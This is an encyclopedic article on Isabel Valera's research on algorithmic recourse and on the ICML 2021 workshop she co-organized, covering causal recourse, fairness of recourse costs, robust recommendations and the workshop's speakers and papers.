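# Isabel Valera and the ICML 2021 Workshop on Algorithmic Recourse

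## What algorithmic recourse is and what Valera had shown about it by 2021

Isabel Valera is a full professor of machine learning at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, and adjunct faculty at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in the same city. She began publishing on algorithmic recourse while leading a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. She and five others organized a one-day workshop on the subject, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning on July 24, 2021.

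Algorithmic recourse means explanations and recommended actions that let a person reverse an unfavorable decision by an automated system. The usual example is a bank that decides whether to lend by feeding an applicant's salary, savings and debts into a model, which is a formula fitted to past data. A rejected applicant may want to know why, and will probably also want to know what to do before applying again. Some of the inputs are actionable features, which the applicant can change directly, such as a bank balance. Applicants can't change their birthplace, and they can change their credit score only indirectly, for example by paying debts on time. If no action available to the applicant would change the output, the model has made a prediction without recourse.

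### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic recourse grew out of a legal debate about explaining automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contains no binding right to an explanation, and that companies could give useful explanations anyway without disclosing how their algorithms work. They proposed the counterfactual explanation, a statement of how a person's data would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Such statements were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The definition holds every other variable constant, and Wachter and colleagues noted that it requires no knowledge of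 the causal structure of the world. That is an advantage for understanding or contesting a decision, but it turned out to be a weakness when the aim is to get a better one.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave recourse its first formal treatment, defining it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable inputs. They objected that the method of Wachter and colleagues could advise someone to change an immutable attribute, and that it might find no workable change even when one existed. Their method applies to linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. It searches only permitted changes, and either finds the easiest one that would change the decision or proves that none would. It produces a "flipset", a list of options such as reducing the number of credit cards from five to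 three or paying a $3,250 debt down to $1,000. They also showed that a linear model with just one immutable input can leave some people without recourse, even if its predictions are as accurate as the data allow.

In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argued that recourse matters morally because it underpins long-term agency and trust. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone might need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family. A person who cannot count on some way around a refusal has little reason to plan like this. They also criticized the existing technical work. Ustun and colleagues had treated debt and having a savings account as actionable, yet an American with a large student loan may never be able to pay it down, and an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open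 an account. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano did not think algorithm designers should decide alone what counts as actionable. They also pointed out that a lender may change its model while the applicant is still carrying out the advice.

### From explanations to interventions

Valera's first paper in the area, *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019), stayed within the framework of counterfactual explanations. Its lead author, Amir-Hossein Karimi, a researcher at the Tübingen institute, was also first author of the three later papers discussed below. The method translates both the model and the measure of distance into logical formulas, so that a standard solver can determine whether any profile within a given distance of the applicant's would get the other decision. If one exists, the program halves the distance and tries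 again; if none does, it tries a larger distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, about ten steps find a profile whose distance is provably within a thousandth of the smallest possible. The method covers decision trees, random forests and neural networks as well as linear models.

Finding the nearest profile is still a different task from telling someone how to reach it. That is the argument of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, the paper that turned Valera's work toward causation. It contrasts two optimization problems. The first is the one behind counterfactual explanations, the smallest change to the data:

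$$\min_{x}\ \mathrm{dist}(x, x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^{F})$$

The superscript F marks the applicant's actual ("factual") data, and h is the model. The second problem is to find the cheapest set of actions:

$$\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A; x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x^{SCF}) \neq h(x^{F}), \quad x^{SCF} = \mathbb{F}_{A}(\mathbb{F}^{-1}(x^{F}))$$

A stands for a set of interventions, which are actions that set variables to new values. The last expression predicts the applicant's data after those actions, using a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. The calculation runs the equations backward to recover the applicant's unobserved circumstances, replaces the equations for the variables the actions set, and then runs the equations forward again. Both problems can include further restrictions, such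 as that age can only increase. Recourse that solves the second problem is called causal recourse.

The paper's loan example shows the difference. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The score is salary plus five times balance, so the applicant scores $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 below the $225,000 cut-off. A counterfactual explanation would be that the applicant would have met the cut-off with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

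Suppose, however, that people in this position save 30% of their salary, so that balance equals 0.3 times salary plus a personal remainder. For this applicant the remainder is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. A raise to $85,000 then brings the balance to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000 and the score to 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000, exactly the cut-off. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the score directly and $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the explanation.

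In this case the explanation only overstates the effort, but an explanation can also recommend a change that doesn't work. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit and an applicant whose margin is 0.5. Raising income by 0.5 looks sufficient, but it works only if spending stays the same. If the applicant spends half of every extra unit earned, income has to rise by 1 unit, and if spending rises as fast as income, no raise is enough.

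Proposition 3.1 of the interventions paper gives the general condition. Suppose a person changes exactly the features on which the explanation differs from their current data. They reach the profile described in the explanation, and so are guaranteed a different decision, if and only if the changed features cause no other variables. The proof is that everything else stays the same if nothing depends on the changed features, but anything that does depend on them changes too, leaving the person with a different profile. The exception is equations with flat stretches, where a cause can change without affecting its result; Karimi and colleagues set these aside as rare. A different profile may still be good enough, as the $100,000 salary would have been, so the proposition removes the guarantee but doesn't establish how often the advice fails. The person could also try to hold the dependent variables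 still, but the explanation doesn't count the effort that takes.

A second result, that the lowest-cost intervention never costs more than a successful action taken from an explanation, follows almost directly from the definition of "lowest-cost". The paper used computation to find how large the difference is. On synthetic data built around the loan example, the explanation-based action (adding $5,000 to the balance) cost about twice as much as the $10,000 raise. This comparison depends on how cost is measured. The raise is the larger change in dollars, but the paper divided each change by the range of that variable in the data, and salaries varied far more than balances.

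They also used German credit records, with gender, age, loan size and repayment period as the variables. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938, the explanation-based method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the predicted repayment period from 24 months to 22. By the paper's measure, this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavorable predictions, the older methods recommended actions that required on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Nobody carried out any of these actions. The researchers estimated the causal equations from the same records by linear regression, then scored the recommendations as if those equations were true. The savings therefore depend on how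 accurate the equations are and how the measure weighs a year of waiting against a smaller loan.

### When nobody knows the causal equations

A bank does not know the true causal equations relating its customers' features, and Karimi and colleagues accepted this as the main limitation of their approach. They replied that anyone who recommends actions faces the same problem, because advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation also makes a causal assumption, either that the features are independent or that people can hold them fixed without effort. This is a fair answer to critics who preferred the older methods, but it doesn't help the applicant, whose bank still lacks the true equations.

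Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, again including Valera, gave a fuller answer in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). On its project page *Accountability and Recourse*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems dates this reply to December 2020, three months before the paper it answers appeared in conference proceedings. The page also lists a paper on the fairness of causal recourse that its authors took to the 2021 workshop.

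The paper first proves that recourse cannot in general be guaranteed without knowing the true structural equations, whatever the amount or type of data available, unless the variables acted upon affect no others. The proof uses two causal models that no data can tell apart. In both, a third variable depends on two others and on a hidden number drawn evenly from 0 to K. When the first two variables are equal, the third equals the hidden number in one model and K minus that number in the other. Since every value from 0 to K is equally likely, both models produce the same statistics, even in a randomized experiment. But if a person's hidden number is known from their data to be 0, an action that makes the first two variables equal sets the third to 0 in one model and to K in the other. If the loan depends on the third variable, the action can therefore succeed in one model and fail in the other.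 In *Algorithmic recourse*, an abstract for a later talk, Valera described such results as proving "the need of complete causal knowledge to guarantee recourse".

Recourse with high probability is still possible. Karimi and colleagues assumed that the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, is known and that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. They then offered two methods. The first uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to a whole family of possible curves instead of picking a single one, as ordinary regression does. Averaging over the curves gives a range of predicted outcomes for the applicant. The method then looks for the action that takes the least effort and whose average predicted output clears the cut-off by a safety margin, which widens as the predictions become less certain. This method still assumes that unobserved influences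 are additive and follow a bell curve. The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses neural networks to estimate an action's average outcome among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect.

The authors tested both on a simulated loan population with seven variables, loosely modeled on the German credit data. Because they had written the equations themselves, they could check which recommendations really worked. These are the results when the lender's model was a linear logistic regression:

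| How the method handles the causal equations | Recommendations that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fits straight lines | 19% | 15.4 |
| Fits one set of flexible curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Averages over many curves (Gaussian process) | 100% | 18.0 |
| Averages over similar people (neural networks) | 94% | 23.7 |

The more reliable methods had a higher recourse cost, by about 14% for the Gaussian process and 50% for the group method. The simpler approaches also failed most often in this setting. With a neural network as the lender's model, straight lines worked 80% of the time, and with a random forest 94%. So the experiments show that a slightly wrong causal model can produce very bad advice, but not that it usually does.

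Neither method removes the need for a correct graph. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. Plečko and colleagues argue that the 2020 paper treats a person's unobserved circumstances as identical before and after the action, whereas a student who retakes an exam may have slept better the second time. This is a little hard on the earlier authors, who had discussed the point and suggested the group method for cases where circumstances change between applications. But that method draws all the relevant circumstances afresh and the Gaussian process method keeps them all fixed, while a real applicant's circumstances presumably change in part.

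### The survey

By the end of 2020 Valera and her co-authors had also surveyed the field. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a 28-year-old software engineer whose mortgage application is rejected and who asks "Why was I rejected the loan?" and "What can I do in order to get the loan in the future?" Its definition of recourse requires an answer to both questions. The organizers later reused some of the survey's wording in the workshop description.

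The survey calls answers to the first question contrastive explanations (its term for counterfactual explanations) and answers to the second consequential recommendations. Finding an explanation requires knowing only how the model's output depends on its inputs, which a bank can examine at will. Finding a recommendation also requires knowing the causal relations among the inputs, which are not part of the model. An explanation can be derived from a recommendation, because the predicted result of the recommended action is itself a profile that the model would accept, but a recommendation cannot be derived from an explanation alone.

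Karimi and colleagues then classified more than 50 technical papers in a table, recording for each algorithm the kinds of model and data it handles, the restrictions it can impose on changes, and whether its answers are provably optimal. The vast majority generated explanations, not recommendations. Karimi and colleagues had introduced this distinction themselves a few months earlier, and three of the entries are their own causal papers. They wrote that the optimization problem for recommendations requires additional assumptions, so researchers often solve the one for explanations instead.

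## Who organized the workshop and what they set out to do

### An earlier meeting

Before the ICML workshop, Valera helped organize a smaller meeting on recourse with Karimi, Amit Dhurandhar of IBM and Karthikeyan Shanmugam. It was planned to last one and a half to two hours. The organizers wrote in their invitation that the field had "recently exploded" with technical, philosophical and psychological papers, and that they wanted to unify this work. They invited Venkatasubramanian to give a philosophical view of recourse. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, and Mark Keane, a computer scientist, were to speak about human and computational studies of counterfactuals.

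More than 50 people registered, and more than 30 groups wanted to give a short presentation. Even at five minutes each, 30 presentations would have taken two and a half hours. The organizers planned a long panel instead, in which every attendee could both ask and answer questions. They proposed several topics:

- how "counterfactual" explanations differ from "contrastive" ones, and how they relate to other ways of explaining a model
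- how explainability interacts with fairness, privacy and strategic behavior (people adapting their data to suit a model)
- what the biggest shortcomings of the research were, and what should come next
- how the people affected best understand explanations, and what researchers should do to get their methods adopted

The invitation is undated, and its only clue to the date is a remark that attendees did not need to register for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. A publication list in Saarland University's staff profile *Amir-Hossein Karimi* dates the 2020 conference to December 6 to 12, and Karimi and colleagues presented their paper on imperfect causal knowledge there on December 9. The next NeurIPS came after the ICML workshop, which the invitation does not mention. December 2020 is therefore the probable date, but nothing confirms it.

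### The six organizers

ICML lists six organizers for the 2021 workshop: Stratis Tsirtsis, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Ana Lucic, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, Isabel Valera and Hima Lakkaraju. Only Karimi and Valera had also organized the earlier meeting, though Byrne and Dhurandhar returned as panelists. The first three were doctoral students at the time, and the other three were established researchers.

Four of the six had ties through the Max Planck institutes. Valera and Bernhard Schölkopf supervised Karimi's doctorate. Tsirtsis names Gomez Rodriguez as doctoral adviser on a personal web page, *Hello world*. Valera had probably worked in Gomez Rodriguez's group too. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Isabel Valera becomes full professor at Saarland University* describes Valera as a former postdoc of the Human-Centric Machine Learning group. Valera lists a postdoc at the Max Planck Institute for Software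 Systems in a short biography, *Isabel Valera*. Gomez Rodriguez is on the faculty there and holds a European Research Council grant for "Human-Centric Machine Learning".

Gomez Rodriguez also lists a paper with Tsirtsis and Schölkopf on making decisions when people behave strategically. This problem is closely related to recourse because a bank that tells applicants how to get a loan must expect them to act on the advice.

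The other two organizers came from outside this circle. Lucic was completing a doctorate in explainable machine learning at the University of Amsterdam. Lucic's *CV* also lists a job modeling credit risk at Canadian Tire Bank, and recourse papers usually use credit decisions as their example. Lakkaraju, an assistant professor at Harvard, had published a 2020 paper with Kaivalya Rawal on summarizing the recourse available to groups of people.

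All six organizers were machine learning researchers. The workshop was also meant to cover law and psychology, and they relied for those subjects on the people they invited and on whoever answered the call for papers.

### The aim and the three questions

The organizers wrote on the ICML 2021 workshop's home page that recourse methods were increasingly common in the machine learning literature but "difficult to operationalize in practice". They wanted to find out how to close this gap between theory and practice and hoped to contribute to wider adoption of the methods.

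Hoping for adoption made sense only if the methods were ready for use, or nearly so. That was open to doubt in 2021, especially since Karimi and Valera had themselves proved that recourse generally can't be guaranteed when the causal equations are unknown. The organizers did invite papers on the shortcomings of existing methods.

The home page also gives an example of an explanation that provides recourse, in which a rejected applicant learns that approval would require earning $10,000 more per year. It is unclear whether this figure counts the extra savings that a higher salary would bring, which made a large difference in the interventions paper's loan example. A lender adopting recourse would have to decide whether to count those savings.

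The organizers planned the day around three questions:

1. What practical, legal and ethical considerations do decision-makers need to account for when they provide recourse?
2. How do people understand recourse explanations, and how do they act on them?
3. Which technical advances in explainability and causality does recourse require?

Each of these requires different kinds of evidence. For the man in the German credit data, the causal recommendation was to wait a year and borrow less. Finding that recommendation is a technical problem. Researchers can support their solutions with proofs, which cover every case that meets their assumptions, and with computational experiments, which cover the data and models they tried. Neither can establish that a smaller loan would shorten this man's repayment period, which would take evidence about borrowers, ideally from a trial that varies the size of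 the loan.

It would take studies of people to learn whether he would understand the advice, believe it and follow it. A psychologist could give different explanations to different volunteers and compare what they understood or said they would do. To learn what rejected applicants actually do, someone would have to follow them for months and record who applied again and who got the loan. The papers Valera had co-written on recourse methods contained no such study.

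The first question has legal, ethical and practical parts. The legal part is whether the bank may use the man's age at all, and whether it must honor its advice if it changes its model during the year he waits. The answers depend on statutes and court rulings, and they differ between countries. The ethical part is what the bank owes him, which requires the kind of argument Venkatasubramanian and Alfano had offered. The practical part depends on facts that researchers would mostly have to learn from lenders, such as how often they replace their models and how much they are willing to disclose.

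Some of these topics carried over from the earlier meeting, which had also covered adoption and how people understand explanations. The legal question and the explicit mention of causality were new.

### Wording taken from the survey

The first three sentences of the workshop description on the ICML site match the start of the abstract of a survey Valera co-wrote, word for word, except that "In this work" has become "In this workshop". They cover the use of machine learning in decisions that affect people's lives, mention values such as fairness and privacy, and define recourse as "providing explanations and recommendations to individuals who are unfavourably treated" by automated systems. Karimi and colleagues first posted the survey on October 8, 2020, and revised it on March 1, 2021, so the wording went from the survey to the workshop.

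The borrowed definition includes recommendations as well as explanations, and the distinction between the two is central to the survey. The workshop's third question, which pairs explainability with causality, follows the same division.

None of this shows who wrote the description. Karimi and Valera were the only organizers among the survey's four authors, and Karimi had uploaded both versions, so one of them seems the most likely source. But the abstract was public, and any of the six organizers could have copied it. The survey supplied the wording for one of the workshop's two public descriptions. The other, on the workshop's home page, opens with demands for transparency in finance, criminal justice and healthcare, and defines recourse more loosely, as "actionable feedback" on how to change a model's output.

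### The call for papers and the awards

*CFP* (Tsirtsis, 2021), the second call for papers, invited work on eleven topics. Several were technical, including causal approaches and methods for images, text and time series as well as tabular data. Others covered studies of how people understand or use recourse, frameworks for putting it into practice, and legal, psychological, behavioral and philosophical perspectives. Two topics closely resemble items from the earlier meeting: how recourse relates to other explainability methods, and how it relates to other ethical concerns such as fairness and strategic behavior.

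Tsirtsis posted this call to an online group, Machine Learning News, on June 11, a week before the deadline. Authors were to hear the decisions on July 9, about two weeks before the event. Submissions had to be anonymous and could run to four pages, not counting references. That is enough for the main idea of a method and a few results. A long proof or the full details of a study with human participants would probably have had to go into the supplementary material, which had no length limit but which reviewers did not have to read.

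The organizers accepted unfinished work, papers under review elsewhere and recently published papers. They planned no formal proceedings, so authors could present a paper at the workshop and still publish it in a journal or at a larger conference. Accepted authors could choose to have the workshop's site link to a preprint or host a PDF. These rules made it easy to gather current research in one place, but they make the workshop's influence hard to measure. A paper presented there may have been complete before its authors saw the call, so its later publication doesn't show that the workshop improved it.

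The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, provided $1,000 for best paper awards. Karimi, Tsirtsis and Lucic chose the winners. Lucic also held a research fellowship at the Partnership at some point.

Organizers also co-wrote three of the eight papers that received ten-minute talks, according to the ICML (2021) schedule: one by Karimi, Valera and others, one by Lucic and others, and one by Lakkaraju with Sohini Upadhyay and Shalmali Joshi. According to Lakkaraju's CV, the last of these was runner-up for best paper. This much overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Anonymous submission offers some protection against favoritism, but less when authors have already posted their papers online or when a committee member knows a fellow organizer's work. The call includes no rule for papers by organizers, so the award by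 itself is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

### Valera's own part

Only two tasks can be matched to individual organizers. Tsirtsis posted the call, and Karimi, Tsirtsis and Lucic, who were all doctoral students, chose the award winners. The schedule lists the speakers for the opening and closing sessions only as "Organizers". Lakkaraju lists the event under the heading "Workshop Chair" without describing the work, and Valera's biography has no entry for the workshop. These sources also don't show who invited the keynote speakers, assigned the reviews or drafted the three questions.

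The evidence therefore shows that Valera co-organized the workshop, but not what practical work Valera did for it. A senior organizer might well have suggested speakers or advised the students, but crediting Valera with either would be a guess. Valera's influence on the subject matter is easier to trace, and appears in the survey, Karimi's doctoral research and the paper on the fairness of causal recourse that both brought to the workshop.

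## What the speakers and papers argued and found

The program had five keynotes, eight ten-minute talks, a panel and two poster sessions. Organizers co-wrote three of the eight talks, including one on fairness by Karimi, Valera and others. The keynote abstracts give the speakers' conclusions but little of their evidence, while the papers detail their proofs and experiments.

### Law and psychology

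Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, first author of the 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations, gave the opening keynote. In law, "recourse" usually means a way to challenge a decision, for example before a court, rather than a way to learn how to get a better decision next time. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of illegal discrimination, that person should not have to earn $10,000 more to get it.

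In *How AI weakens legal recourse and remedies*, Wachter argued that automated decisions undermine the safeguards in EU data protection and non-discrimination law. The European Commission had recently proposed its AI Act, which would require bias testing, and Wachter questioned whether Europe was ready for this. Wachter thought existing bias tests, which often came from the United States, protected marginalized groups too little and clashed with European legal requirements.

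Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist at Stanford University, spoke about counterfactual simulation, or imagining how events would have gone if something had been different. According to ICML's abstract, he argued that people organize their knowledge in causal mental models and use counterfactuals to judge causes, explain events and hold others responsible. The abstract describes these conclusions as empirical but includes only "some thoughts" on what they mean for recourse. One possible consequence is that loan applicants misread counterfactual explanations. Someone told that a higher salary would have secured a loan may imagine their savings growing too, although the explanation holds savings fixed.

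Lara Kirfel and Alice Liefgreen contributed a paper on how people react to such explanations. Its main finding is its title, *Actionability Shapes People's Perceptions of Counterfactual Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues later cited it in *GAM COACH* (2023) when they argued that what counts as actionable differs from person to person. If so, a developer can't use a single list of actionable features for everyone.

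### When no action would work

Berk Ustun, who had co-written the first formal treatment of recourse, spoke about predictions without recourse. These occur when the search for a helpful action is infeasible, meaning that no action meets all of the search's conditions.

For example, a lender might give 4 points to applicants who have never defaulted on a loan, 3 to those with a savings account and 2 to those without credit card debt, and approve anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who defaulted years ago, has no savings account and owes money on a credit card gets 0 points. Opening an account and paying off the card would raise the total to 5, which is still too low for approval.

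The refusal still has a counterfactual explanation, that the applicant would have had 6 points with no default and no card debt. This explanation is accurate, but the applicant cannot undo a past default.

In *On Predictions without Recourse*, Ustun (2021) argued that developers should make sure recourse is feasible even where they may not wish to provide it. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Actionable Recourse in Machine Learning*, suggests why. Ustun pointed out there that a lender will refuse a person without recourse for as long as it uses the model, so the person has no control over a decision that affects their livelihood. A lender might answer that a past default is good evidence of risk. The dispute is then about whether accuracy justifies a refusal the applicant cannot change, which a search algorithm cannot settle because it can only identify the people affected.

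### Equal predictions and unequal effort

Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University gave the last keynote, on recent progress in analyzing fairness with causal methods. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen et al., 2020), which Karimi and Valera co-wrote, applied such methods to recourse. Research on fairness usually compares the predictions that different groups receive, but this paper compared the effort that people in each group need to change those predictions.

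They began with two groups that have the same average income, but one group's incomes are spread twice as widely. A credit card company approves everyone above the average, and in this example that rule predicts perfectly who should get a card. Half of each group gets one, so the rule passes several standard tests of fairness. But rejected people in the more spread-out group are, on average, further from the cut-off. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, rejected people in the more spread-out group need an increase of about 1.6, compared with 0.8 in the other group.

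Gupta and colleagues had already proposed in 2019 that rejected members of different groups should on average be equally far from the decision boundary, the line between profiles that a model accepts and rejects. This test would detect the problem in the income example. It can still fail to detect unequal effort, because it doesn't account for how changing one feature affects a person's other features. In the earlier loan example, two applicants who can change only their salary are equally far from the boundary if both are $25,000 short of the cut-off. One saves 30% of any raise and needs a raise of $10,000. The other sends all spare money to relatives and needs a raise of the full $25,000.

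Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore measured effort as the cost of the cheapest successful intervention, which they wrote as *r*. They proposed two criteria:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cost}} = \max_{a,a'} \left| r(G_a^-) - r(G_{a'}^-) \right| \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ind}} = \max_{v,a} \left| r(v) - r(v_a) \right|$$

The group criterion, on the left, compares the average cost for the rejected members of each pair of groups. The individual criterion compares the cost for each person, *v*, with the cost for their "counterfactual twin", the person the causal equations predict they would have been in another group. Recourse is fair by either criterion when the difference is zero.

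Fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness to individuals. In the proof, everyone has a hidden value of 0 or 1, with equal probability. In one group, the feature that the model uses equals the hidden value, and in the other it is the opposite value. The model accepts people whose feature is 1. Both groups then have the same acceptance rate and the same average cost of recourse, yet every person would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

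The researchers also proved that a lender can achieve individually fair recourse by using only inputs that group membership does not affect. The proof assumes that the same actions are open to both versions of a person at the same cost, which fails if, for example, a law bars one group from certain jobs. Limiting the inputs can also make a model much less accurate. In simulations where a linear rule generated the correct decisions, models that used all the features were right 86% to 90% of the time, and the restricted models only 65% to 67%. Adding the hidden causes of the excluded features restored the accuracy without making recourse unfair. But the researchers had generated these hidden values themselves, and a real lender would have to estimate them under assumptions that it can't test.

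The full paper also includes a case study on Adult, a data set from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model did not use sex, age or nationality as inputs, but people's recourse costs still differed from those of their counterfactual twins by 24 units on average and 62 at most. The largest difference was for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The method recommended that she work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. For her twin, an older American man, it recommended professional school and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5.

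The size of the gap depends heavily on the units. The 67 units are the 67 extra hours, so on this scale a professional degree takes less effort than six more hours of work a week. The difference in the advice is more informative. Because education counted as so little effort, the search would have recommended it to the woman too if it had found a degree that changed her prediction.

The paper suggested subsidies as an alternative to changing the model. In the income example, the company could equalize effort perfectly only by approving everyone or no one. In one simulation of subsidies, everyone in the more spread-out group whose income was more than 1.5 below the average received 1.5. Nobody's decision changed, but by the paper's equations the gap in average effort fell from about 0.8 to 0.1. The subsidy that reduced the gap most was also the most expensive, and society would pay for it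 instead of the company.

### Changing the prediction but not the outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) objected to Valera's approach in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. Causal recourse looks for actions that change the model's output, whether or not they improve the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

Their example is an insurer that predicts how risky a car is to insure. Cautious drivers tend to choose minivans, so the model learns to treat minivans as low risk. A reckless driver can get a better prediction by buying one, but won't drive any more safely. If many reckless drivers do this, minivans stop indicating caution. Once the insurer retrains its model on the new data, the advice to buy a minivan no longer works.

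As a remedy, König and colleagues proposed "meaningful" recourse, which adds a condition to the optimization problem:

$$\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A; x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x^{SCF}) \geq t \quad \text{and} \quad y^{SCF} \geq t$$

Here *t* is the cut-off and *y* is the real outcome, such as safe driving, scored so that higher is better. An action must now bring both the prediction and the outcome over the cut-off. The insurer can keep using minivan ownership to predict risk, but must not recommend buying a minivan. People who want to audit or contest the model would get a separate explanation, which should reveal that owning one affects the prediction.

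This requires even more causal knowledge than the original method. The insurer has to know the equation that produces the outcome as well as those for the features, and the features have to determine the outcome completely. If that equation is unknown, the authors offered a weaker version, "effective" recourse, which allows only actions on causes of the outcome. It requires the causal graph, and the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome has to stay the same when people act. They proved that prediction and outcome then improve together if the model was perfect to begin with. They left incomplete causal knowledge for later work.

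They argued that gaming a model is bad for applicants as well as insurers, because the advice may stop working. This is persuasive if many people follow the same advice and the insurer retrains its model soon, but one driver who buys a minivan this month will probably still get the lower price. They acknowledged that even real improvement may not be enough if the good is scarce, because the cut-off can rise when more people qualify.

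### Advice that survives a new model

Lenders also retrain their models for reasons that have nothing to do with recourse. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, presented a method called ROAR for finding recommendations that still work afterward. It solves this problem:

$$\min_{x''}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(h_{\delta}(x''), 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

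The applicant's current profile is *x*, and *x″* is the recommended one. The symbol δ stands for a change to the model's weights, and Δ is the set of changes that the method guards against. The loss, ℓ, is large when the changed model would reject the recommended profile. The cost to the applicant is *c*, and λ sets how much that cost matters. The algorithm finds the change in Δ that would most damage the current recommendation, adjusts the recommendation to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the result settles.

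The researchers tested it on three data sets, each in two versions: the German credit records before and after coding errors were corrected, 2,102 small-business loans in California from different years, and the records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. They trained one model on each version, generated recommendations with the first model and checked them against the second. The table gives the results for logistic regression, with the average cost in parentheses. A dash means they had no causal graph for the data.

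| Method | Corrected credit records | Loans from different years | Different school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 54% (1.02) | 31% (3.57) | 29% (8.37) |
| Ustun's search | 53% (0.85) | 16% (1.50) | 43% (5.29) |
| ROAR | 94% (3.13) | 98% (3.14) | 67% (10.88) |
| Causal recourse | 93% (4.73) | – | – |
| Causal recourse with ROAR | 100% (6.77) | – | – |

Ordinary recommendations often failed after the model was updated, and ROAR's failed much less often. But on the credit records, ROAR's took three times as much effort to follow as counterfactual explanations. Causal recourse did almost as well as ROAR there, although it wasn't designed to survive updates. Upadhyay and colleagues thought the causal graph might explain this. A simpler possibility is that causal recourse moved applicants further past the cut-off, as the greater effort it required suggests.

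When the lender used a neural network, ROAR replaced it with a linear approximation around each applicant. After the update, 97% of ROAR's recommendations worked on both the business loans and the student records. On the credit records, 72% worked, compared with 47% of counterfactual explanations. Under the original model, however, all the counterfactual explanations for the credit records worked, compared with 78% of ROAR's recommendations.

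The paper also proves a minimum probability that ordinary recommendations will fail after certain updates, if the data follow a bell curve. It proves an upper limit on the extra cost of robust recommendations too, but this limit is very loose. At 95% confidence, one of its terms alone is about 1.2 times the largest distance between any two possible profiles, so the measured costs are more informative.

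All of this puts the burden on the applicant so that the lender stays free to change its model. A lender could instead promise to honor its advice for a fixed period, an idea that König and colleagues credit to Wachter and colleagues.

### Eleven methods compared

Researchers needed a common way to compare the many available methods. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) presented a free software library that runs eleven methods on the same data and models. The team used three data sets: Adult, criminal records for predicting reoffending, and the records of 150,000 borrowers for predicting financial distress. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. They measured the size of the recommended changes, how many were unnecessary, how many altered a forbidden feature such as sex, how often the decision changed, and how long the calculation took. They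 also checked whether people with profiles similar to the recommended one received favorable predictions, as a sign that the recommended profile was realistic.

No method was best on every measure. On Adult with the neural network, a random search took a hundredth of a second and always changed the decision, but it made nearly four unnecessary changes per person. An adapted version of Ustun's search made no unnecessary changes but succeeded only 28% of the time, and only 7% of the time on the borrowers' records. The success rate is a flawed measure because, as Ustun's keynote makes clear, it does not distinguish a method that overlooks a workable action from one that correctly finds none.

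Another group of methods accounts for correlations between features to suggest realistic profiles. On Adult, these methods changed an average of 1.2 to 1.8 of the three features that were supposed to stay fixed (sex, age and race). A suggested profile can therefore resemble those of successful applicants and still be useless as advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues left out causal methods because they usually need the true causal graph, so their benchmark did not compare Valera's approach with the others.

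The other five talks were *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, on learning causal relationships from how people adapt to a model; *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*; *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*; *CounterNet*, which trains a model to make predictions and explanations together; and *CF-GNNExplainer*, which explains predictions about data arranged in networks.

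### Evaluation and real use

Been Kim of Google Brain addressed the gap between research and practice in a keynote called *Decision makers, practitioners and researchers, we need to talk*. Kim gave six pieces of advice under the acronym WATSOP and called them "oversimplified but practical". Kim advised practitioners to remember "wrongness", "atrack" and testing, and researchers to remember skeptics, objectives and proper evaluations, and promised concrete steps for each.

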